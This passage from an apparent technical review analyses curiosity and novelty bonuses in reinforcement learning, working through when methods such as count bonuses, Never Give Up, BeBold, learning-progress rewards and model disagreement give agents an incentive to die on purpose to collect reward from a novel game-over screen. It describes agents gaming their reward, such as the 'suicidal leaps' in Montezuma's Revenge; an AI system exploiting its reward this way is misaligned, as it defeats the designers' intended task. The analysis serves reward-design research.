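The overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same plan already account for. An agent that plans to visit the same uncertain doorway twice gets little reward for the second visit.

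In the three noisy grid worlds, RND, forward-model curiosity and three other bonuses fell to almost no successes. Only CIG and Plan2Explore kept succeeding, and CIG did better than Plan2Explore in all three. The change was most striking for APT, which rewards the agent for reaching states far from the others it has visited. In the hardest grid world, APT had about twice as many successes as CIG when there was no noise, but almost none when there was.

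The results on the other two tasks were less clear. In the robot maze, CIG kept nearly all of its coverage, while RND stalled near the start. But RND had also stalled early without the noise, so the coloured walls can't be the main reason. In the button puzzle, the noise had less effect, and RND kept most of its coverage. This may be because the arm has to reach the centre button to trigger the noise, whereas an agent in a grid world can use "drop" at any time. One combined bonus did better with the noise than without it, which Joseph and colleagues cannot explain.

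CIG had the best overall results across the 12 tasks. The tests show that a bonus based on disagreement can withstand noise that the agent triggers itself, but they include no deaths. Disagreement would probably not prevent an agent's first few deaths, because the five networks' predictions would also differ for a game-over screen that had rarely appeared in their training. It should remove the lasting reward from the random trapdoor, since the networks' predictions would converge on the odds.

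Joseph and colleagues also standardise the rewards, which makes below-average ones negative. With an episodic return, an agent can avoid negative rewards by ending the episode early, so a bonus that solves the noisy-TV problem would still need to be tested for this behaviour.

| | Static game-over screen | Noisy TV |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too little data about the screen | Randomness in the transition or the picture |
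| Duration | Fades as the agent sees the screen more often | Lasts as long as the noise does |
| Effect on the episode | Ends it and sends the agent back to the start | Leaves it running while exploration stalls |
| Kind of fix | A memory of novelty that survives resets, and a return that counts what the agent loses by dying | A reward that leaves out error no training can remove |

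## Do caps on novelty and discounts for repeat visits stop it?

The novelty of a fixed game-over screen wears off by itself, but in some of the worked examples that took hundreds of deaths. A designer can try to shorten this by making the bonus fall faster with repeat visits, capping it, or giving it only once per episode or once in all of training. Researchers developed most of these methods to improve exploration, and their experiments rarely record deaths. But we can use the formulas to calculate the bonus for an agent's first, tenth and ten-thousandth game-over screen, and compare it with what the agent loses by restarting.

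### What repeat visits add up to

Suppose an agent sees the same game-over screen 10,000 times. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th viewing gives it about 198.5 in total, and a bonus of $1/n$ gives it about 9.8. If only the first viewing earns a bonus, the total is 1.

| Bonus | 1st screen | 10th | 10,000th | Total | Deaths that pay, far pit | Deaths that pay, near pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
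| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 198.5 | 3 | 776 |
| $1/n$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 9.8 | 1 | 27 |
| First visit only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns use bonuses ten times as large, as in the worked example, with $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that dies at the far pit loses 5.12 in reward by restarting, compared with 0.36 at the near pit, which is ten steps from the start.

The totals for $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$ have no ceiling. After $N$ visits, the smallest bonus so far is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the total is at least

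$$N \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

and this passes any limit if $N$ is large enough. For $1/n$, we can put the visits into groups. Visits 3 and 4 give at least 1/4 each, visits 5 to 8 at least 1/8 each, and visits 9 to 16 at least 1/16 each. Every group adds at least 1/2, and there is always another group, but each one takes twice as many visits as the last. Between 10,000 and 100 million visits, the $1/n$ total only grows from 9.8 to 19.0, while the $1/\sqrt{n}$ total grows from 198.5 to almost 20,000.

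Even with an unlimited total, the agent stops gaining by dying once the next bonus is smaller than what the restart loses it.

A faster decline hurts exploration. Kolter and Ng's proof shows that a $1/n$ bonus can't guarantee near-optimal play. *Deep Curiosity Search* describes a more concrete problem, which also applies to the platform game. If the agent finds the key only after the route to the locked door has stopped earning it novelty reward, it has no reason to go back to the door. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) also describes vanishing rewards as a weakness of both count bonuses and prediction error.

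*Deep Curiosity Search* also tested the extreme case, in which each place gives a reward only once in all of training. Its agents get a reward of 1 for touching a new tile of a grid laid over the game world, and the method normally wipes the grid at the start of each game. Agents trained this way reached a median of 3,500 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the researchers never wiped the grid, the agents scored nothing. The researchers think the reward disappeared before the agents could learn from it.

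### Limits and rescaling

*Clipping* replaces any bonus above a limit with the limit itself. Suppose the designer clips the bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$ at 1. The first and tenth game-over screens now give 1 each, and the ten-thousandth still gives 0.1. At the far pit, the agent no longer gains from any death, because 1 is less than 5.12. At the near pit, the agent still gains from each death up to the 776th, because the bonus stays above 0.36 until then. Over 10,000 deaths, the total bonus falls only from about 1,985 to 1,900.

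A limit below 0.36 would work at both pits, but it would also apply to discoveries the designer wants. If seeing the key for the first time would have earned the agent 10, it would now earn less than the agent gets for taking four steps on new ground.

Burda and colleagues clip the input to RND rather than the bonus. They subtract each pixel's mean brightness, divide by its standard deviation, and limit the result to between −5 and 5. Without the limit, a pixel that is almost always black could take an extreme value when the game-over text lights it up. Clipping may reduce the disagreement between RND's two networks on that screen, but it doesn't cap that disagreement, which determines the bonus.

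Designers also rescale the bonus, because the size of prediction errors varies between games and during training. *RLeXplore* (2024) found that almost all the intrinsic rewards it tested needed rescaling, and that agents failed to explore without it. The usual method divides each bonus by a running standard deviation, which measures how much recent bonuses or returns have varied.

Dividing the bonus by the standard deviation doesn't change whether an agent trained only on novelty gains by dying, but it does change how the bonus compares with the game score. Suppose the first game-over screen has a bonus of 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so the agent receives 5. Much later, the agent has stopped finding anything new and all its bonuses have fallen to a hundredth of their original size. The ten-thousandth screen has a bonus of 0.1, but the standard deviation is now 0.02, so the agent still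 receives 5. If the key is worth one point, the game-over screen is worth five times as much as the key in both cases.

Rescaling therefore cancels any fading that affects all the bonuses equally. But if the agent keeps finding new rooms while the game-over screen becomes familiar, the standard deviation stays large and the screen's bonus fades as usual. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), a method based on prediction error, moves its running averages 1% of the way towards each new batch of experience, so the divisor would catch up with a general fall in the bonuses within a few hundred batches. A small added constant keeps the divisor from dropping below 0.0001, and the bonuses would start to fade again only once the divisor got that low.

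Some forms of rescaling create new problems. For every method it compares, *DEIR* (2023) subtracts the running average from the bonus before dividing. This makes below-average bonuses negative, which can bring back the incentive to escape them by ending the episode. *RLeXplore* got more reliable results in *Super Mario Bros.* by mapping the smallest bonus to 0 and the largest to 1, which limits the reward for a game-over screen to 1. But if the smallest and largest values come from recent play, the largest bonus always becomes 1, even when the agent has seen everything many times.

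### A memory that empties at every reset

Per-episode memory keeps rewards from vanishing, but it can also make the game-over screen count as new every time.

*Deep Curiosity Search* avoids part of this problem because it reads the agent's position from the game's memory. The game-over screen earns the agent no reward unless the position changes when it appears, but wiping the grid lets the agent earn rewards for all the old tiles again. When the researchers wiped the grid after every lost life instead of every game, the agents made the "suicidal leaps" described earlier and scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even the normal version has a drawback, since it rewards agents for exploring every dead end in every game.

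*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* measures novelty by the number of steps between screens. A network trains on pairs of screens from the agent's own play and learns to tell pairs that are a few steps apart from pairs that are much further apart. During an episode, the agent compares each new screen with those in its memory and receives

$$r_{\text{int}} = a\,(b - C)$$

where $C$ is close to 1 if the new screen seems to be within a few steps of the remembered ones and close to 0 if it doesn't. The constant $a$ sets the size of the reward. The agent adds a screen to its memory only if the reward is large enough, and the memory empties when the episode ends.

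A game-over screen is one step away from the edge of the pit, so by this measure it should give little reward on the first visit and on every later one. The paper uses the same argument to explain why its agents, unlike forward-model agents, did not keep firing a weapon at the walls. But the argument may not always hold, because the method sets $C$ to the 90th percentile of the comparisons instead of the highest, to avoid being misled by a single bad comparison. If the memory holds 200 screens, about 20 of them have to seem close before the game-over screen counts as familiar.

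The constant $b$ determines whether the reward can be negative. With $b = 0.5$, familiar places give a negative reward. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) point out in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that this penalises an agent for running in circles. It could also teach an agent to end the episode. They use 0.5 when all episodes have the same length and prefer 1, which rules out negative rewards, when the length can vary.

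In randomly generated mazes where the goal was never in the starting room, agents with this bonus scored 24.7 on average, compared with 11.2 for forward-model curiosity and 8.6 without curiosity. A version that kept training the comparison network during play reached 40.5. These mazes do not test the argument about game-over screens, because the episodes ended at a time limit. In one task with frequent rewards, the bonus lowered the score from 22.8 to 19.9, but the version with continued training did not lower it. Hao and colleagues add that this kind of memory may not scale to environments with very many states.

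### Never Give Up

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combine per-episode and lifetime novelty:

$$r_{\text{int}} = r_{\text{episodic}} \times \min\{\max\{m, 1\}, L\}$$

The per-episode part, $r_{\text{episodic}}$, is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts similar screens in the current episode. The multiplier $m$ measures lifetime novelty. It is 1 when RND's error for the screen equals its running average, and it rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that average. The formula keeps $m$ between 1 and $L$, which the researchers set to 5.

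With exact counts, the first game-over screen gives a reward of up to 5. The tenth gives between 1 and 5, depending on how quickly RND learns the screen. The ten-thousandth still gives at least 1, because the screen is new in that episode and the multiplier can't go below 1. Over 10,000 deaths, the agent gets at least 10,000, about 50 times the total from a lifetime bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The multiplier may stay above 1, since it depends on how RND's error on the screen compares with its average error, which also falls during training.

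Whether the agent gains by dying depends on the first visits it gives up. Suppose a level has 100 places. The agent reaches the first 60 at a rate of one per step, but each of the other 40 takes ten steps. To keep the sums simple, let a first visit give 1, a repeat visit 0 and the familiar game-over screen 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that has just reached the 60th place faces these choices:

| | Die now | Visit the other 40 places first |
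|---|---|---|
| Return stops at death | 1 | 9.4, plus a little for dying afterwards |
| Return continues through the reset | 100 | 11.2 |

With an episodic return, the agent should keep playing until it has visited all 100 places. After that, it earns nothing by staying and 1 by dying, so the per-episode bonus only postpones the death. With a non-episodic return, the agent should die as soon as new places become harder to reach, because the reset makes the 60 easy places new again and lets it earn 1 at every step forever. A non-episodic return therefore suits a lifetime bonus much better than a per-episode one.

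Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested agents in random mazes whose wall colours changed at every step. The agents were rewarded only for novelty, and they could end an episode at any time by stepping into a wall, which loaded a new maze. Agents with the Never Give Up reward learned to avoid the walls and searched each maze branch by branch. Agents with RND also avoided the walls, but they didn't need to explore because the changing colours kept giving them new pictures. The researchers explain that hitting a wall would have limited the agents' reward, which matches the calculation for an episodic return. They measured how much of each maze the agents covered, but not how often the agents hit a wall.

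A novelty bonus that never fades can distract an agent from its task throughout training. In *Pong*, an agent with this bonus finished with an average score of −9.4, while the same kind of agent without it scored 20.9. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore trained one network to play in 32 ways, each with a different weight on novelty, including a weight of zero. With the weight at zero, the network scored 19.6 in *Pong* but only 533 in *Breakout*, where the agent without the bonus scored 838.

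Removing the lifetime multiplier cut the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from about 10,400 to 3,000, but in *Pitfall!* the single agent did better without it. One of the researchers' explanations is that RND encourages agents to keep interacting with danger, and *Pitfall!* has many hazards in each room. The highest limit they tried on the multiplier, 10, worked best in *Montezuma's Revenge* but was slightly worse in *Pitfall!*.

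Later agents kept the same intrinsic reward and got better at deciding when to use it. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues describe an agent that beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames. It learns the values of novelty and score in separate networks, and a controller chooses how much to explore based on the scores so far. A game-over screen that is new in every episode evidently didn't stop this agent from playing well.

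### Rewarding only a rise in novelty

A designer can also reward the agent for moving from a familiar place to a newer one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, use the bonus

$$r_{\text{int}} = \max\left(\frac{1}{N(s')} - \frac{1}{N(s)},\ 0\right)$$

where $N(s)$ and $N(s')$ are the lifetime visit counts of the old and new states. The agent receives it only on its first visit to $s'$ in an episode. In practice, the researchers replace $1/N$ with RND's error. A later version of the method goes by the name NovelD.

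A death can easily meet these conditions. If the agent has stood at the edge of the pit 400 times and never seen the game-over screen, falling in gives it $1 - 1/400 = 0.9975$, almost the full bonus for a new state. The once-per-episode rule makes no difference, because the game-over screen appears only once per episode.

Suppose this pit is the only way to die and the agent falls in every second time it reaches the edge. The edge then always has twice as many visits as the screen, and the bonus for the $n$th death is

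$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{2n} = \frac{1}{2n}$$

The first death gives 0.5, the tenth 0.05 and the ten-thousandth 0.00005. The total over 10,000 deaths is about 4.9, half the total from the plain $1/n$ bonus.

The method gives better protection when many hazards lead to the same screen. An agent that has already died 50 times and is standing on a newly found ledge for the third time gets nothing for jumping off, because the screen's novelty, $1/51$, is less than the ledge's, $1/3$. In the version Mu and colleagues describe, the designer can multiply the old state's novelty by a constant before subtracting it, and a constant below 1 weakens this protection.

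But the bonus for playing on can disappear as well. The agent gets no bonus for moving between two neighbouring places it has never seen, because novelty does not rise. Deep in unexplored ground it may therefore get very little reward, which in the worked example means a lower $p$ and a smaller loss from restarting. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they want the agent to keep crossing the boundary between explored and unexplored regions. Their method solved the 12 hardest tasks in a set of randomly generated grid worlds, while every other method they tested failed completely in at least half of those tasks.

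*Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (Park and Lee, 2026) looks for the same boundary by rewarding the agent for being in a state where a few actions lead to much more novelty than the rest. This method did better than NovelD in most of the paper's simulated-robot tasks when both used the same measure of novelty. An agent with this reward might not have to fall into the pit to earn it, since standing at the edge already puts the agent one action away from a rare screen. The method needs more computation because it has to learn to predict the results of actions the agent hasn't tried.

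### Novelty that survives a restart

Agents that use software face a similar problem when they can return to an app's start page and repeat the same actions. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that a state must never count as new again once the agent has visited it. Otherwise, the agent could collect reward by cycling through a few states without exploring.

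The JAMEL system measures novelty by *code coverage*, a record of which parts of a program have run. The agent gets 1 if its action makes the web app run any code that has not run before, and 0 otherwise. The record persists when the browser returns to the start page. If a game used this reward, the agent would get 1 at the first game-over screen for running the code that displays it, and 0 at later ones unless they ran new code.

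Tian and colleagues let a language model explore 86 web apps over many episodes. They cut each episode after its last rewarded action, discarded episodes with no reward, and trained a smaller model to imitate what was left. They tested this model for 50 steps in each of ten unfamiliar apps. On average, 20.7 of its actions ran new code, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two other open models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which received the full history and screenshots, reached 20.9 but used about 22 times as many input tokens.

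*Deep Curiosity Search* made no progress with rewards that each tile gave only once. Such rewards worked here, probably because JAMEL stores the successful episodes and trains on them afterwards, so its agent doesn't have to find the same reward repeatedly to learn from it. JAMEL's model learns by imitation and doesn't maximise a return, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reinforcement-learning agent would stop quitting.

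Code coverage can miss discoveries too. In the platform game, the same code might draw every ledge, so finding the one with the key might add no coverage. Rewards also become rarer as the agent works through an app's easy features. In the shopping app Pinduoduo, JAMEL went long stretches without finding anything new, often because it kept clicking on parts of the page that a pop-up blocked.

### Turning the bonus down when it costs points

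The game score can also tell the agent when novelty has become a distraction. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, require the agent to maximise score and novelty together without scoring less than the best policy for the score alone. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so they train a second policy on the score only and use it for comparison. The main policy's reward becomes

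$$r = (1 + \lambda)\, r_{\text{ext}} + r_{\text{int}}$$

$\lambda$ rises when the main policy scores less than the score-only policy and falls when it scores more. A higher $\lambda$ makes points count for more relative to novelty.

Suppose each death lowers the agent's discounted score by 1, and ignore the novelty it loses by restarting. With the bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$, the first game-over screen gives 10, so the agent is better off alive only if $\lambda$ exceeds 9. For the tenth screen, the threshold is about 2.16. The ten-thousandth gives only 0.1, so the agent is better off alive even with $\lambda = 0$.

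Chen and colleagues tested the method with RND on 61 Atari games and reported consistent gains. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method matched ordinary RND, which did much better than training on the score alone. In *James Bond*, where RND lowered the score, the method matched the score-only agent. Chen and colleagues did not look at deaths specifically.

The method can only discourage deaths that lower the score. If neither policy has found any points yet, as is usual early in *Montezuma's Revenge*, their scores are equal and $\lambda$ does not rise, however often the agent dies. Later, the method may suppress exploration that would lower the score for a while before raising it. If the score-only policy is stuck at a low score, the main policy only has to match that, so it can keep dying before it reaches points that neither policy has found.

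## Does rewarding learning progress instead of surprise remove the incentive?

Rewarding learning progress does not entirely remove the incentive. The agent is rewarded when its prediction error falls. It gets no such reward from television static, which it cannot learn to predict. But it can learn to predict a game-over screen that always looks the same, so its first deaths can still earn a reward. In the simplest version, the total reward from the screen is limited, however often the agent dies. Some versions may even penalise the first death.

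### Two rewards from 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward for surprise and a reward for progress in the same year. The first rewards the agent whenever its model's prediction is wrong. As the model improves, the reward shrinks, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber then pointed out the flaw now known as the noisy-TV problem.

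The second reward needs another network, the confidence module, which learns how large an error to expect from the model in each situation. If $C$ is its estimate before it learns from the latest step and $C'$ is its estimate afterwards, the reward is

$$r = C - C'$$

This is positive when the expected error falls and negative when it rises. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these changes.

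Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon found the states where its model could still improve.

*Subjective functions* (2025) describes a later agent, built by Oudeyer and colleagues in 2007, that seeks states where it expects its squared error to fall. The main difficulty is that errors in predicting raw sensory input are very noisy, so real improvement is hard to tell from chance. Some later work by Oudeyer and others therefore rewards *competence progress*, which is improvement at reaching goals. In the platform game, such an agent would earn reward for getting better at climbing the ladder. If falling into the pit were one of its goals, it could also earn some reward for getting better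 at that, but falling takes very little skill.

### What the screen pays in total

Suppose the prediction error for the game-over screen starts at 1 and halves with each death. A reward for surprise pays

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$$

and a reward for progress pays

$$\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) + \left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac18\right) + \dots = 1$$

In the second sum, each error appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so everything cancels except the first error and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. With $e_0$ for the first error and $e_N$ for the error after $N$ deaths,

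$$(e_0 - e_1) + (e_1 - e_2) + \dots + (e_{N-1} - e_N) = e_0 - e_N$$

Errors can't be negative, so the total reward for learning progress on the game-over screen never exceeds the initial error, $e_0$, however many deaths the agent takes to learn the screen. With a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total grows without limit as the agent keeps dying.

| | Total surprise | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
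| Fixed game-over screen | at most 2 | at most 1 |
| Noisy TV with a constant error of 1, watched $N$ times | $N$ | about 0 |
| Level with 1,000 separate transitions to learn | at most 2,000 | at most 1,000 |

The level offers 1,000 times as much progress as the screen, and also 1,000 times as much surprise. Switching the reward from surprise to progress therefore removes only the television's value and doesn't make the level any more attractive compared with the screen.

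### Why the first death can still pay

If every prediction error in the game halves with each visit, learning progress is always half of surprise. Halving all the rewards doesn't change which choice is best, so an agent that gains by dying under one reward also gains by dying under the other.

In practice, some things are easier to learn than others, and this can make the game-over screen relatively more rewarding. In the worked example, the agent gets 0.1 per step in surprise on new ground and 0.02 on familiar ground, so it loses about 5.12 by restarting from the far pit. Suppose the screen's error starts at 4. Under a reward for surprise, no death then gives the agent a net gain.

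Now suppose the agent's error falls by 90% with each death on the game-over screen, but by only 20% per visit elsewhere in the game. The first death gives 3.6 in progress. New ground gives 0.02 per step and familiar ground 0.004, so the loss from restarting shrinks to about 1.02. The first death now gives more reward than the agent loses by restarting, but the second gives only 0.36, which is less than the loss.

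The numbers are made up, but the preference for easy material is part of the design. Schmidhuber wanted a system that would learn the easy parts of its environment before the harder ones, and a game-over screen that never changes is among the easiest things in a game to learn. A progress reward could therefore make an agent more likely to die on purpose early in training, but also make it stop doing so sooner.

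### Measuring progress on noise

The table's figure of about 0 for the noisy TV depends on how the agent measures its progress. The obvious method doesn't work well on noise. It compares the model's error on the latest observation before and after the model trains on that observation.

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the television that shows 0 or 1 at random. The television shows 1, and training moves the prediction a fifth of the way there, to 0.6. The error on that frame falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent earns a reward of 0.1. The television then shows 0, and training moves the prediction to 0.48. The error on this second frame falls from 0.6 to 0.48, so the agent earns 0.12. It could keep earning rewards this way forever without getting any better at predicting the next frame.

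*Learning Progress Monitoring* (LPM), the method that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by comparing the error on a new observation with the error the agent would have expected from an older model. It uses two networks. The dynamics model $f$ predicts the next observation, and its error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference from what the agent then sees:

$$\varepsilon = \log\big(\text{MSE}(o', f(o, a))\big)$$

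The error model $g$ learns from a short queue of recent errors. Both networks retrain at regular intervals. Because the errors in the queue come from before the latest retraining, $g$ estimates how wrong the previous version of $f$ would have been. The reward is the difference:

$$r = g(o, a) - \varepsilon$$

On static, the old and new versions of $f$ are equally wrong on average, so the reward averages zero, though it still fluctuates from frame to frame.

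Hou and colleagues also relate the reward to *information gain*, which measures how much new data changes what the agent believes about its environment. Under certain assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two observations gets the larger reward, so it is weaker than the monotone relationship they describe.

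### What LPM would pay for a death

With the logarithm, each halving of the error on the game-over screen gives a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 gives the same reward as one from 1 to 0.5. If each death halved the error, the tenth would earn as much as the second. The total reward also has no fixed ceiling. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its starting value gives about 6.9 in all.

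But the logarithm also removes the advantage of a screen that looks very different from the rest of the game. If the error on new ground also halves with each visit, a step there gives the same 0.69 reward as a death. If the agent had nothing left to learn on the walk back, it would lose about 44 in reward by restarting from the far pit, and no death would increase its total reward. Even if the screen's error fell by 90% per death and the error on new ground by only 20% per visit, the agent would gain 2.3 from dying in the far pit and lose about 14 on the walk back.

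The first death is a special case because neither network has seen it. Suppose the error model has learned that pressing right usually leads to an error of 0.02, and the error for the game-over screen is 1. The reward is then

$$\log 0.02 - \log 1 \approx -3.9$$

If both networks learn from this death and the error on the game-over screen then halves with each death, the agent needs six more deaths to recover the reward it lost. Schmidhuber's second reward could have the same effect, since an unexpected death would raise the confidence module's estimate.

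Hou and colleagues do not discuss this, and it depends on what the error model predicts for situations it has not been trained on. The same penalty would apply to the first step into a new room, but it doesn't seem to have hindered their agents. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they report that the reward spiked when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps. Any penalty must therefore have been brief, presumably because the networks were retrained so often.

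### How well LPM explores

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts predicted noise took about 400 steps and gave the random transition a higher reward until then. EDT, which rewards the agent for observations that seem many steps away from earlier ones in the episode, continued to give the random transition a higher reward.

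In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM had the best results in both tests with noise. It reached 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, EDT came first with 1,276.

LPM's advantage is clearest when something can distract the agent. In MountainCar without noise, LPM covered 76.5% of the position-and-speed bins, less than four of the six other methods did. With the noise control added, it covered 67.0%, more than any other method. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM earned points within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores.

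### Progress over everything the agent has seen

A model can improve on the latest observation while getting worse at everything else. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang) therefore starts from a broader reward. After each training step, the agent would earn the total fall in the model's error over all the transitions visited so far.

Calculating learning progress directly takes too long, because the agent would have to test its model on its whole history after every step. A run of 35,000 steps would need over 600 million tests. But the undiscounted sum of rewards over the whole run telescopes, so each visit contributes the model's error at the time of the visit minus its error on the same transition at the end of training.

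Nobody knows that final error in advance. Bhaskara and Wang replace it with an estimate of the error that a fully trained model would still make, which they call the baseline. The reward becomes

$$r = e(s, a) - b(s, a)$$

where $e$ is the current error and $b$ is the estimated baseline. A small network called the critic supplies the estimate. At each step, the world model predicts what the agent will observe, and the agent records the error. The model then trains on the observation, and the agent measures the error again. The critic learns to predict this second error, and its output becomes $b$. It only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is easier than predicting it.

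Both of Schmidhuber's ideas are special cases of this formula. Setting $b$ to zero gives the reward for surprise. Using the second error as $b$, without a critic, gives the simple before-and-after version of progress.

With Curiosity-Critic, the reward for watching a noisy TV goes to zero, because the baseline (the error a fully trained model would still make) equals the noise. The reward for dying still equals surprise, because a fully trained model would predict a fixed game-over screen without error, which makes the baseline zero. If the error starts at 1 and halves with each death, the rewards for the screen add up to 2, whereas rewarding only the drop in error would give a total of 1.

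In practice, the critic might overestimate the baseline at first, because the world model still makes large errors just after it has started to learn something. The first few deaths would then earn slightly less reward than they would if the agent were rewarded for surprise alone. In a blog post about *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara describes a cat that knocks a mug off a table, finds out what happens, and loses interest. An agent with this reward should similarly lose interest in the game-over screen.

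### The comparison in the grid world

Bhaskara and Wang compared nine methods in their grid world, where 450 cells always showed the same pattern and the other 450 showed new static on each visit. They trained each method in five runs of 35,000 steps and then measured the world model's error on the learnable cells.

| Reward | Late training in the learnable half | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0% | 7.11 |
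| RND on the pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| Before-and-after progress | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| RND on the position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic with a lookup table | 32.0% | 1.91 |
| Curiosity-Critic with a neural critic | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Oracle that knows the true noise | 95.3% | 1.74 |

The neural critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. The world model's error dropped below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on the position and 34,400 for before-and-after progress.

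The before-and-after version did worse than random moves, which suggests that measuring progress on a single frame misleads an agent. But random moves are hard to beat in an open grid, since an agent that wanders will spend plenty of time in both halves. Bhaskara and Wang expect random moves to do much worse in a maze.

The time an agent spent among learnable cells doesn't fully explain how well its model learned them. The agent with a count bonus spent more time there than the agent with RND on the position, but its model's final error was more than twice as large. The lookup-table version had the second-lowest error of the methods without inside knowledge, even though its agent spent most of late training in the noisy half.

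The agent in this test also didn't plan ahead. It usually moved to whichever neighbouring cell had recently given the most reward, much like an agent with a discount factor of 0, so it would have ignored the walk back after a death when choosing a move.

### Asking several models, or subtracting the noise

A reward for disagreement among several forward models, like Plan2Explore's, also disappears on static. It might be very small for a first death too. If all the models have trained on a figure that keeps walking, they may all make the same wrong prediction, that it will walk past the edge of the pit. Disagreement could then rise after the first fall or two, as the models learn about the pit at different speeds, and vanish once they all predict the screen correctly. Nobody seems to have measured this for a game-over screen.

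Disagreement can also vanish while there is still more to learn. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, used a group of networks that estimated future returns instead of the next observation. Because the networks learned from shared targets, they became so similar that their disagreement was only about $10^{-7}$, which underestimated how much was left to learn. Furutanpey and Dustdar had to replace it with a bonus based on visit counts. Forward models don't share targets of that kind, but a designer would still have to check that they stay different enough to disagree.

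In Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test, an agent rewarded for disagreement had the best coverage without noise, at 91.2%. With noise, its coverage fell to 61.0%, second only to LPM.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network with two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how far off that prediction is likely to be because of noise. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted noise:

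$$r = \lVert o' - \hat{o}' \rVert^2 - \lambda\,\hat\sigma^2$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to subtract. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward for watching the television that shows 0 or 1 is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ once the network has learned how random it is. A fixed game-over screen has no noise to subtract, so an agent with a good variance estimate gets the full surprise reward for its first death and less for each later death.

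The reward is unreliable until the network has learned the noise. In MountainCar, the agent covered 33.0% of the bins without noise and 13.2% with it. If the network overestimates the noise, the reward also becomes negative, which can give the agent a reason to end the episode.

### Learning progress without retraining

Most progress rewards require the agent to keep training its model during exploration. Large sequence models, such as language models, can also learn from their input without changing their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) asks whether in-context learning could replace the repeated training.

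They first trained a sequence model on random exploration of many environments and then froze it. The model's predictions now depended only on the history in its input, and the researchers used them to reward a separate exploring agent. As a standard, they took information gain about the environment's hidden rules. They prove that, on average,

$$\text{surprise} = \text{information gain} + \text{randomness of the outcome}$$

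A coin toss, for example, has a surprise of 0.69 and an information gain of 0.

Their own reward measures how much an observation helps with what comes later. The model predicts the rest of the episode twice, once with the observation $s_t$ in its input and once with $s_t$ hidden. The agent earns the improvement:

$$r_t = \sum_{t' > t} \big[\log p(s_{t'} \mid \text{history}) - \log p(s_{t'} \mid \text{history without } s_t)\big]$$

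Suppose seeing the key raises the model's probability for a later observation, the open door, from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent's reward for seeing the key is then $\log(0.8/0.1) = \log 8 \approx 2.08$.

This reward does not always equal information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can equal it in general if the next state depends on the current one and outcomes are partly random. Their reward also goes to observations that only help predict the next one, such as a picture of a falling figure just before it lands. The problem disappears when each outcome depends only on the chosen action and the hidden rules, as in a series of separate experiments. The reward then approaches information gain as the series gets longer. The platform game doesn't meet that condition, because pressing right is fatal only at the edge of the pit.

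All three of their tests do meet it. In the first, the agent samples an unknown function that is noisier in some places than in others. The second is the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, and the third is *Alchemy*, where the agent works out how potions change stones. In *Mastermind* and *Alchemy* without noise, the reward for surprise did about as well as the best alternatives. When the researchers added random outcomes, it did worse than choosing at random. Their own reward and a standard form of learning progress still worked well in all three tests.

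Under this formula, the agent would get no reward for a game-over screen, even on its first death, if the model's input ends with the episode. The screen would be the last observation, so there would be nothing left to predict and the sum would be zero. If the input continued through the reset, the agent would be rewarded for the screen only to the extent that it helped to predict later observations.

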